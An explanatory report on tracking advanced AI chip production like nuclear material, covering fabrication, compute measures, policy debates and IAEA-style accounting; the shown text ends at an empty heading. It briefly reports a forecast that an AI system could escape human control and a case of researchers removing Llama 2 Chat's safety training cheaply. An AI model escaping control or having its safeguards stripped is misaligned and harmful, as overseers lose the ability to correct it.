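# Tracking Advanced Chip Production as a National Security Concern

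## What is an advanced AI chip, and what would tracking its production involve?

An AI chip is a data-centre processor built for AI work. The best known is Nvidia's H100, and others include Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres to train AI models and then run the models for the public. Only a few firms can make the most advanced chips, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of these chips and the machines that make them. Some officials, lawmakers and researchers want states to go further and monitor chip factories, chip output and improvements in the chips themselves, much as inspectors monitor nuclear material. Whether this is possible depends largely on how chips are made and where they go afterwards.

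The American restrictions are export controls, which require a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods or know-how to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs them. Compute governance is the broader idea of steering AI by monitoring, allocating or restricting the hardware it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes export controls as one form already in use, along with subsidies for chip factories, public computing centres for academics, and reporting duties for very large training runs.

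### Compute, training and inference

"Compute" in AI means computing power. An AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, its parameters, and using the model means multiplying and adding them over and over. The natural unit of compute is therefore one arithmetic operation, and the natural measure of a chip is how many operations it performs per second. On paper, the H100 performs 1,979 trillion, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases on AI and its hardware. That rating is for 8-bit numbers, which the chip stores in eight binary digits. Longer numbers are more precise but slower to process, and doubling their length usually halves the speed.

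Chips differ so much that counting them is a poor guide to computing power. Epoch AI converts every fleet into "H100-equivalents" by dividing a chip's rated 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls this an imperfect proxy, because real performance can fall well short of the rated speed. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs achieve 40 to 70 per cent of rated speed.

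Training is the process that produces a model. Software feeds the model enormous quantities of text, compares its predictions with what comes next, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer users' questions, with the parameters fixed. Training and inference differ greatly in how many chips they need at once.

For training, the numbers run from thousands to hundreds of thousands. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a run on about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips at a single site. Interruptions and slowdowns cost 51 hours, a tenth of the total, which implies that the run lasted about three weeks. That was well short of the largest runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in an AI news publication, cites leaked data according to which OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s, the generation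 before the H100, for 90 to 100 days. In the same article Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that a run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 chips. The arithmetic is easy to check:

time = operations ÷ (chips × rated speed × share of that speed achieved)

With 200,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated performance, the job would take about 73 days. A developer with half as many chips could still do it in twice the time.

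Running one copy of a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it, "perhaps only a few dozen" by Sastry and colleagues' estimate, but a popular service runs many copies. They also collect industry estimates, some from as early as 2019, that put inference at between 60 and 90 per cent of AI computing. Inference appears to take a smaller share at the leading developers. Transformer cites an estimate of 44 per cent for OpenAI, and Epoch AI believes that Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. The same chips can do either job, and a developer can move them from one to the other. Counting someone's chips therefore gives an upper limit on the training they could do, but doesn't show what they are actually doing.

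### From design to data centre

Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips that succeeded the H100's. Nvidia's engineers design a Blackwell chip with specialised software and hand over the design as a set of patterns, one for each layer of the circuit. Nvidia has no chip factory, or fab, of its own. It uses a foundry, which is a company that runs fabs for other firms' designs. That foundry is TSMC of Taiwan, which makes the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips.

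The fab builds circuits on wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film, etches or deposits material where the pattern allows, and cleans the wafer. Repeating these steps for every layer takes months. The projection step is called lithography, and the finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light from machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Each generation of the manufacturing process is called a node and has a name in nanometres. The name once gave the size of the smallest features on the chip. It no longer matches any physical dimension, as Sastry and colleagues note, but a smaller number still means a more advanced process.

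A finished wafer carries many copies of the same circuit in a grid, and each copy is called a die. Machines test every die with fine probes because some will have defects. The share that works is called the yield. Yield matters more for AI chips than for most others because their dies are about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so one flaw can spoil a large piece of silicon. Manufacturers switch off the broken part of some flawed dies and sell them as slower products.

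A working die must be joined to memory before it becomes an AI chip. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the "memory wall", the limits on how much data the memory holds and how quickly and efficiently that data moves, as the binding constraint on running large models fast. To ease this constraint, AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that other companies make in other fabs. Advanced packaging joins the processor to these stacks through wiring far denser than a circuit board allows. A Blackwell chip combines two processor dies with eight stacks of HBM. If HBM or packaging capacity runs short, working processor dies sit in storage, and a count of dies overstates the supply of finished chips.

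After a final test, the chip goes to a server manufacturer. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, for example, is a cabinet-sized rack containing 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors that manage them. The AI chips share a network fast enough for each to read another's memory directly. Chips therefore often cross borders already installed in a server or a whole rack.

Once chips are sold, it can be unclear whose they are, because the company that buys them may not be the developer that uses them, and the two may be in different countries. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) finds that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Chips also take time to enter use, and Epoch AI assumes that this happens between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia books the sale.

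Finished chips end up in data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known one is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with computing power equal to 1.5 million H100s. *MLPerf Training v6.1*, a report by the German trade publication Hardwareluxx, lists 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips at the site. Epoch AI counts each of these chips as roughly 2.5 H100s, which gives a total of about 1.4 million, close to the *Trends in AI* figure. The chips will stay in use there for several years unless the owner moves or resells them.

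### Capacity, output and processor advances

"Tracking chip production" can mean three different undertakings, and each calls for its own records.

Factory capacity is what a fab could make: the tools it has and the number of wafers it can process in a month. The records that matter are the toolmakers' sales and servicing logs, and the fab's own log of wafers started. Getting from wafers to chips takes three more numbers:

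chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ processor dies per chip

Suppose a fab starts 10,000 wafers a month, each wafer holds 60 large dies, and each chip needs two dies. At a yield of 70 per cent, the fab makes enough dies for 210,000 chips a month; at 35 per cent, it makes enough for 105,000. An outsider who knows every machine in the fab but not the yield could therefore be wrong about output by a factor of two. The fab may also be able to make phone processors on the same node, in which case the mix depends on customers' orders. Capacity is only an upper limit, and actual output can be far lower.

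Tracking output means recording the finished chips and who has them, ideally in a registry. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk points out that manufacturers already mark advanced chips with unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove. It proposes a registry that would list each chip's owner, record every transfer, and remove chips that break or are retired. Outsiders without such a registry estimate sales instead. Epoch AI does this from earnings reports, company statements, analysts' figures and press coverage, and most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals span a factor of about two. These estimates are good enough for a world total, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put at more than 15 million H100-equivalents sold so far, but they cannot show where a particular chip went. The largest concentrations of chips can also be tracked through the data centres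 that house them, which are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* follows their construction through satellite images and building permits.

Processor advances are gains in what one chip can do, from either a better design or a better manufacturing node. Counting chips does not measure these gains. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 TPUs, 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power in those shipments doubled, because newer, more powerful models made up more of the total.

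Evidence of how advanced a chip is comes from specification sheets, benchmark results and, for the node, laboratories that buy the chip, cut it open and measure it under a microscope. The main public benchmark is MLPerf, which times how long a system takes to train various models to a set accuracy. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports training performance gains of up to twofold for Nvidia's newest generation. At the January launch, Nvidia had promised that some models would need only a quarter as many chips to train, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia kicks off next-generation AI with Rubin* (2026). The two claims may not cover the same workload, but the difference is a reason to prefer measurements to launch-day figures.

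Benchmarks have weaknesses too. Companies choose whether to take part, so a state that wanted to conceal a new chip would keep it out. Benchmarks also measure software and hardware together. Hardwareluxx found that better software alone had raised AMD's results by about 20 per cent on unchanged chips, and Nvidia's by 20 to 85 per cent depending on the task. Measuring how much the chips themselves have improved requires separating out these software gains.

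Improvement also comes in jumps. Epoch AI calculates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by an average of 49 per cent a year since 2023, but it barely changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips took over the market. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. After accounting for better performance per dollar, the remaining growth of about 1.7-fold a year must come from buyers spending more.

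## Why do some policymakers want chip production watched like nuclear material?

Supporters of tracking seldom spell out their whole case, but most of them rely on an argument of this shape:

1. Advanced AI bears heavily on national security.
2. Building it, and running it at scale, takes large amounts of specialised hardware that few companies can make.
3. States can track that hardware, and they cannot track data, algorithms or talent nearly as well.
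4. States should therefore track the hardware, starting where companies make it.

The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that tracking would do more good than harm, and much of the criticism concerns that assumption. Supporters also disagree about what tracking is for. Some want to keep the United States ahead of China, while others want a way to restrain AI wherever anyone builds it.

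### Why AI, and why hardware

Most officials who call AI a security matter have military uses in mind. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, advanced chips power command and control, surveillance, cyber operations, nuclear weapons development and autonomous weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (former head of Google) and Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI), raises further concerns. It warns that a state with a large lead in AI could locate its rivals' nuclear submarines and mobile launchers, and so leave them unable to retaliate. It also warns that terrorists could use AI to make a biological weapon, and that an AI system could escape human control.

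Those are forecasts, but a more concrete case came up on 3 December 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee. That morning, CNBC had reported, citing a private intelligence firm's documents, that a Chinese satellite company used 16 Nvidia A800 chips to train a model that identifies aircraft, ships and military targets in satellite images (Gioino, 2026, *‘You don’t make Uncrustables’*). If the report is right, it supports the claim that AI chips have military uses, but it also shows how hard it is to control those uses through hardware, because 16 chips fit in two servers and a system designed to find large clusters would not detect them.

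The hardware argument is therefore mainly about the most capable general-purpose models. The computing used to train notable AI systems grew about 350 million-fold in 13 years, Sastry and colleagues report, doubling roughly every six months. The number of operations a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers spending more on chips. They kept spending because more computing reliably produced better models. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law, and it has roughly this form:

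error = constant × compute^(−b)

"Error" here measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, and b is a small positive number. If b is 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about 11 per cent. Each further cut of that size takes ten times as much computing as the one before, and few developers can afford to continue. Scaling laws are less reliable for predicting how well a model will do a particular job, where improvement can be sudden.

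Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. That figure probably overstates the effect of compute. Models trained with more compute also tend to be newer and to come from developers with better data and engineers, and a correlation does not separate these causes.

### Four properties of computing power

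Chips might still be the best thing to watch even if data and talent mattered as much. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons: chips can be detected, people can be denied access to them, they can be counted, and their supply chain is concentrated.

Detectability means that outsiders can find large clusters of chips. Eight H100s and the server around them use 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A site that size is hard to hide, although an owner could put the chips underground or inside another industrial plant. Finding the site also doesn't reveal what runs in it, and when Sastry and colleagues wrote, most large data centres did ordinary computing rather than AI.

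Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two users also cannot use the same processing time at once. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict. Once someone posts a paper or dataset online, others can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

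Inspectors can measure computing power by counting chips and looking up their speed and memory and the bandwidth of the links between them. Talent has no comparable measure, since citation counts, for instance, vary by field and favour older researchers.

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, and some steps in making them have only one supplier. By comparison, each dual-use good on the list kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that coordinates its members' nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The concentration of the chip supply chain is a reason to track chips at production, because a government can compile a full inventory far more easily at a handful of fabs than at thousands of data centres after the chips have dispersed.

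Sastry and colleagues rate each ingredient of AI, and the finished model, on all four:

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

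These scores are judgements, not measurements. The argument relies heavily on the low scores for trained models. A trained model is a file, so once it is stolen or released, many people can have copies. Each of them can then run it on so few chips that a regulator is unlikely to find them. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on the use of AI will not be enough against the gravest risks, and that governments must also monitor its development, most practically by tracking compute.

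### Who holds the view

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Under its scheme, a seller of high-end chips would apply for a licence that named the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Companies with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or relocation. Officials would also verify that old chips were scrapped, so that nobody could report them as scrapped and secretly resell them.

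Hendrycks and colleagues aim chip controls mainly at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. To hold back superpowers, they rely instead on deterrence, since they expect each superpower to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate through AI. Yet their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that reroutes its chips to China. A register built to keep chips from terrorists would work just as well against a rival state, and governments would be tempted to use it that way.

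Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, calls chips and chipmaking tools "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He likens selling them to the Chinese Communist Party to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Amodei argues that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity and that the critical period for building very powerful AI probably falls within those years, so a chip sold now does more damage than one sold later. He asks for a ban on sales, not an inventory, but nobody can enforce a ban without knowing where the chips go. The comparison with finished weapons is a stretch, since even enriched uranium, as Sastry and colleagues point out, has a narrower set of uses than a capable AI model.

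In Congress, the usual comparison is with conventional arms. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told the Ripon Society (2026), a Republican policy group, that the United States would not sell China a fighter jet or an Abrams tank and should think as hard about its best chips. The committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025) announced his bill, which would give Congress the kind of review it has had over arms sales since 1976. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, explains that the Commerce Department would send each proposed licence to Congress, which would have 30 days to block it by joint resolution. Bloomberg's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the draft covered any processor at least as capable as Nvidia's H20. Congress's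 power to block licences would be limited, because a president can veto a joint resolution and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

A separate bill from Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would give American companies first refusal on advanced chips before anyone could export them to countries under an arms embargo. Neither bill had become law by late June 2026, according to Banks's office (2026).

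Senators from both parties raised similar concerns at the hearing on 3 December. Huang faced questions about chips smuggled to China, and Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, asked whether the country could trust companies with its most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said that no American she had met wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records both statements. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Huang that Nvidia's chips "can be weaponized", and asked whether the Department of War should review them before Nvidia sells them abroad and whether Nvidia should be considered more like a defence contractor. Huang replied that there are always unintended trade-offs. Mast had made a similar complaint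 that week after questioning Nvidia's general counsel, saying that the company probably had "controls like a video game chip making company" (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026).

### An American lead, or restraint everywhere

Scott spoke of a race that will have a winner and of preserving American "sovereignty and dominance". On that view, the United States should track chips to stay ahead, and its own progress is not part of the problem. Warren also wants to keep chips from China's military, but told the committee that "we need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence", which presumably includes development in the United States.

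In an interview with Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk, Anthropic's chief, Amodei, said that fear of a race and support for export controls "aren't really opposed". If the United States and China are level at every stage, each has good reason to keep pushing ahead whatever the danger. A clear lead would give the leader room to slow down. This reasoning is sound only if the leader chooses to slow down, and export controls don't require that.

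Others want an international body to impose the restraint. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Senate that the United States should lead the creation of an agency to verify how developers use computing power. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes such proposals as an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors account for the world's civilian nuclear material. The new agency would track the global flow of chips and check that developers used them as declared.

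These aims call for different kinds of tracking. To preserve an American lead, Washington has to watch chips on their way to China and the output of China's own fabs, but it does not need to let anyone count the chips in Memphis, where the largest known data centre is. A scheme to restrain AI everywhere must count those chips first and let someone other than their owner inspect them. A senator can therefore consistently support the export register and oppose the inspections. China has little reason to help with a register meant to keep it behind, but it might have some reason to join one that bound both countries.

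### The case for selling American chips

Nvidia and its allies in the Trump administration argue instead that the importance of chips is a reason to sell them abroad. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to promote exports of the whole American AI "stack", from chips to applications. Supporters of exports say that developers write software for the chips they have, so foreign companies that build on American chips will keep buying them. They expect those sales to fund the next generation of chips and let Washington keep some influence over the buyers. If the United States leaves a market, they argue, a Chinese supplier will take it and grow strong enough to compete elsewhere. Huang told the senators that cutting ties with a country like China would concede between 40 and 60 per cent of the world, and that "you'll never be allowed to win it back", according to Alabama Public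 Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026).

Supporters of chip sales to China distinguish them from sales to its army. When the administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, it limited the quantity and barred military use. Nvidia said that selling to customers the Commerce Department had vetted struck "a thoughtful balance" (The Independent, *AI boss says chip sales to China ‘like selling nuclear weapons’*). It also said that critics of the policy were "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors" (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says US 'Selling Nuclear Weapons to North Korea'*, 2026).

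Amodei replies that this resembles arming North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Both companies have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who want them. The disagreement is largely about how soon AI becomes decisive. If the next few years determine who leads, a share of the chip market in 2035 matters little by comparison. If AI spreads slowly, as most technologies have, then permanently losing a market is a serious cost and delaying China by a few years achieves little. The case for controls also depends on whether they speed up China's own chipmaking. The two sides are closer on exports to other countries, and Mast's bill would speed up sales to allies.

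Huang also doubts that tracking is practical. He told the committee that the supply chain is so large that it is "difficult", if not "impossible", to tell exactly where Nvidia's chips end up, which challenges the claim that states can track hardware. But he added that no company can stop smuggling alone and that industry and government must do it together, which sounds more like a reason for a public register than against one. Nvidia has meanwhile deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, as Huang says in Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026).

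### Containment under another name

Beijing sees the controls as containment, meant to hold back China's development in the name of security. Its objection is strongest where American rules apply outside American territory, for example to a Malaysian company that rents computing time to a Chinese one. In November 2026 the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries. According to Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, published in the state-run Global Times, China's Ministry of Commerce responded that the measures interfered with normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries and destabilised the semiconductor supply chain.

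Critics outside China make this complaint too. Bernabei and colleagues recount that France's AI Commission said President Biden's executive order on AI reinforced American dominance by slowing foreign development. In the American press, Wilkins (2026), in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, calls "national security" a vague phrase that hides the defence of a US-led economic order.

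Scott's talk of dominance makes this objection hard to dismiss. Still, a policy that serves American power may also keep chips out of weapons programmes. The objection is much more damaging to hopes for an international system, because governments that see chip tracking as an instrument of American policy will not readily send in their records.

### Nonproliferation or resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the nuclear comparison. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that limits on who may have AI will eventually fail because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of matching any given capability keeps falling. They think trying to impose such limits would also do harm, by reducing competition and leaving society dependent on a few models and exposed to any flaw in them. They would rather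 build resilience, society's ability to absorb and repair damage from AI, whoever has it. For instance, an email system that catches phishing protects its users whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

Much of the evidence in Sastry and colleagues supports them. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. Researchers with one chip and $200 removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose parameters anyone could download. A state that obtains a bomb design still has to produce the uranium or plutonium, whereas someone who obtains a trained model can use it without paying for the expensive training.

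Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute may affect when a capability spreads, and who gets it first, more than whether it spreads. But new capabilities tend to appear first in the largest models, which only a few developers can train, and the delay before others catch up gives time to build resilience. On this account, controls on compute and resilience depend on each other. The remaining dispute is over whether some harms are too large to absorb. Sastry and colleagues would reserve controls on compute for risks so grave that nobody could repair the damage afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restricting access is the right response even to those risks.

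### Privacy and concentrated power

Bernabei and colleagues ask who would verify, how the verifiers would keep the information secure, and what they would learn about private citizens and companies. They cite the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple help it unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court could settle whether a government may compel such help. A rule requiring monitoring software on every AI chip could revive that dispute on a larger scale.

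The usual reply is that the rules would affect very few people. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Biden's order would have required cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers who rented enough computing for a training run of 10^26 operations, which cost at least $100 million at the time, more than any private individual spends. But a fixed threshold covers more people every year. If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49 per cent a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2023, the same run will cost about $14 million after five years, which is within reach of many ordinary businesses. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing thresholds at least annually.

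How much privacy is at stake also depends on what officials track. Counting wafers and finished chips at a fab could expose a manufacturer's trade secrets but reveals nothing about anyone's private life, whereas monitoring what runs on the chips could reveal a great deal. Sastry and colleagues hope for technology that would show a regulator only whether a computation complied with the rules, perhaps as a single yes or no.

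Careful engineering does less to address the worry about power. An authority that decides who gets chips controls a resource that much of the economy may come to depend on. It could favour companies with good connections or deny chips to its critics, and if the chips have a remote off-switch, an intruder could take control of that too. Sastry and colleagues raise most of these dangers themselves and propose legal limits on what regulators may demand, judicial review, internal inspectors and public reports. These safeguards work where courts are independent and governments obey them, but a global system would include states where neither is true. Much of the danger, though, comes from the power to withhold or disable chips, and a legislature could set up a register of chips without giving anyone that power.

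## How is nuclear material tracked, and how much of the method fits chips?

Nuclear safeguards are mostly bookkeeping. A state declares what nuclear material it has and where, every site keeps accounts, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare the accounts with what they find at the site. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. Its safeguards glossary says their purpose is to give other countries "credible assurances" that a state is keeping its commitments and to deter cheating through the risk of early detection. Inspectors cannot stop a government that has decided to build a bomb.

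### Accounts, inspections and seals

A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. The full procedures begin after mining, once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, and end when a reactor has consumed the material or nobody could practicably recover it. In between, the material belongs to a "material balance area", a plant or part of a plant where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves and take stock of what is inside.

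The operator logs every change and takes stock at intervals, usually once a year. Material accountancy, as the IAEA calls the method, then compares the books with the stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Receipts here include anything the site produces, and shipments include anything it uses up or discards. At some facilities, all the material is in separate items, such as fuel assemblies, that inspectors can count and identify one by one. The result should then be zero, and any other figure calls for an investigation. Other facilities handle material in bulk, as liquid, gas or powder. Instruments are imperfect and some material sticks to pipes, so inspectors expect a nonzero result and check whether measurement error could explain it. The IAEA puts the normal error (one standard deviation) at 0.2 per cent for an enrichment plant and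 1 per cent for a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel.

The inspectors' work is "similar to the audit of a bank", according to the IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities*. They check a site's records against the state's reports and then confirm that the material is there. They count and weigh items, use radiation detectors to examine what is inside closed containers, and send small samples to a laboratory. Dust and other traces from the site can reveal undeclared material. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a container or run a machine, so inspectors don't have to start over each time. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge".

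This work takes a moderate number of people. The IAEA's *Serving Nuclear Non-Proliferation* lists 1,353 facilities and other locations under safeguards, 25,600 seals, 1,414 cameras, and 14,066 days of field work for a year in which inspectors still had to quarantine. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might enforce an AI treaty, cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. The building boom has since added more, but the number of large sites would not by itself overwhelm an agency of the IAEA's size.

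### How much matters, and how soon

Inspectors need to know how large a loss to look for. The IAEA's unit is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235). For less enriched uranium, which needs more processing, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

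These figures are not the minimum that a bomb requires, though people often read them that way, as *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often and its member states would have to pay for the extra inspections, so the choice of figure depends partly on budgets.

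The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that the time allowed for detecting a diversion should roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for their oxides, one to three months for spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. At each plant, the yearly balance should therefore show that no significant quantity has been removed in small amounts, and more frequent checks should show that nobody has taken one all at once.

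Even with these goals, bulk plants are hard to police. At a plant that handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. *Plutonium books don't balance at UK plant* (Ball, 2005) reported that Britain's Sellafield site could not account for about 30 kilograms of plutonium in 2004, enough for seven bombs. There was no evidence that any had left the site, and the gap may have been an accounting error. A real loss came to light two months after Ball's article. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*, a broken pipe at Sellafield had spilled acid containing around 160 kilograms of plutonium onto the floor of a processing cell. The leak had begun at least seven months before anyone found it.

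Chips have no natural significant quantity. Half the chips needed for a training run can complete it if they are used for twice as long, whereas half the uranium needed for a bomb is not enough however long it is kept. A chip threshold therefore has to specify a period as well as a number. It also has to fall over time, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability. The IAEA's quantities for enriched uranium, by contrast, have not changed since 1980.

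Training is the nearest equivalent of conversion, so the length of a training run determines how often inspectors need to visit. Inspectors who came every three months could miss an entire 73-day run on 200,000 H100s, and Microsoft AI's smaller run lasted only about three weeks. If inspectors found the diverted chips afterwards, they could take back the hardware, but the owner would probably still have a copy of the model.

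### A balance for chips

Suppose a data-centre site opens the year with 100,000 chips, receives 50,000, ships 45,000 and counts 104,600 at the end:

100,000 + 50,000 − 45,000 − 104,600 = 400

The 400 missing chips are less than 0.4 per cent of the 105,000 that should be there. At a plutonium plant, a gap of that proportion would be well within normal error. But finished chips are items that can be counted one by one, so the gap should be zero. If the records include serial numbers, inspectors know which 400 are missing and can ask whether somebody scrapped them, returned them to the manufacturer or mistyped a shipment.

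Whether 400 missing chips are enough to worry about depends on the chip model. A US rule now applies at the equivalent of roughly 750 H100s. 400 H100s would fall below that threshold, but 400 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, would count as about 1,000 and exceed it. The accounts must therefore record the model of each chip as well as the total.

A dishonest owner would try to make the count come out right. The IAEA's list of concealment methods translates easily to a data centre. The owner could borrow chips from another site for the day of the inspection, fill the empty slots with dummies, or report working chips as scrap. Simultaneous inspections and serial numbers would catch most borrowing. To catch dummies, inspectors would have to make chips prove themselves, for instance by running a test computation, but they wouldn't have to test them all. With a random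 sample,

chance of finding a dummy = 1 − (1 − dummies ÷ total)^(chips tested)

If 400 of the 105,000 chips are dummies, inspectors must test about 785 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 40 are dummies, they must test about 7,900 for the same chance. Large thefts can therefore be detected with far fewer tests than small ones.

Even a small percentage error in a world register would also mean a large number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, drawing on an Epoch AI census, put the world's stock at 20.2 million AI chips, counting each chip as one whatever its power. One per cent of that is 202,000 chips, about eight times as many as OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4. A register that was 99 per cent accurate could therefore miss enough chips for a very large training run. Most of a real discrepancy would probably be broken chips and clerical errors scattered over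 thousands of sites. It would be dangerous only if someone had collected working chips in one place, and inspectors could not determine from the total alone whether that had happened.

### The fab as a bulk plant

A fab is harder to audit than a data centre because its output depends on the yield, which the fab itself reports. A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month with 60 dies on each would make 600,000 dies a month. If the true yield is 70 per cent and the fab declares 68 per cent, it reports 12,000 good dies a month as rejects. Those are enough for 6,000 two-die chips a month, or 72,000 a year. The IAEA lists overstating discards among the ways a plant could conceal the diversion of nuclear material.

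In one respect, though, a fab is easier to account for than a reprocessing plant. No silicon gets stuck in the pipework, and the good and bad dies from a wafer must add up to 60. The uncertainty is whether the dies reported as bad really are. Inspectors could require the fab to keep its rejects and could test a sample of them. Nuclear accounting has a close precedent in "retained waste", material that an operator judges unrecoverable for now and takes off the inventory but must keep in storage under safeguards. There would still be arguments over how to classify the partly defective dies that manufacturers sell as slower chips.

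Chipmakers would also object that yield is a trade secret. States raised a similar objection about nuclear plants, and the rules let them ask for a special balance area around any commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors measure only what crosses its boundary. At a fab this would protect the recipe but not the yield, which inspectors could work out from the numbers of good and bad dies coming out. A chipmaker would have to trust the inspectors with its yield, or the inspectors would have to accept a wider margin of error.

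### Chips compared with uranium

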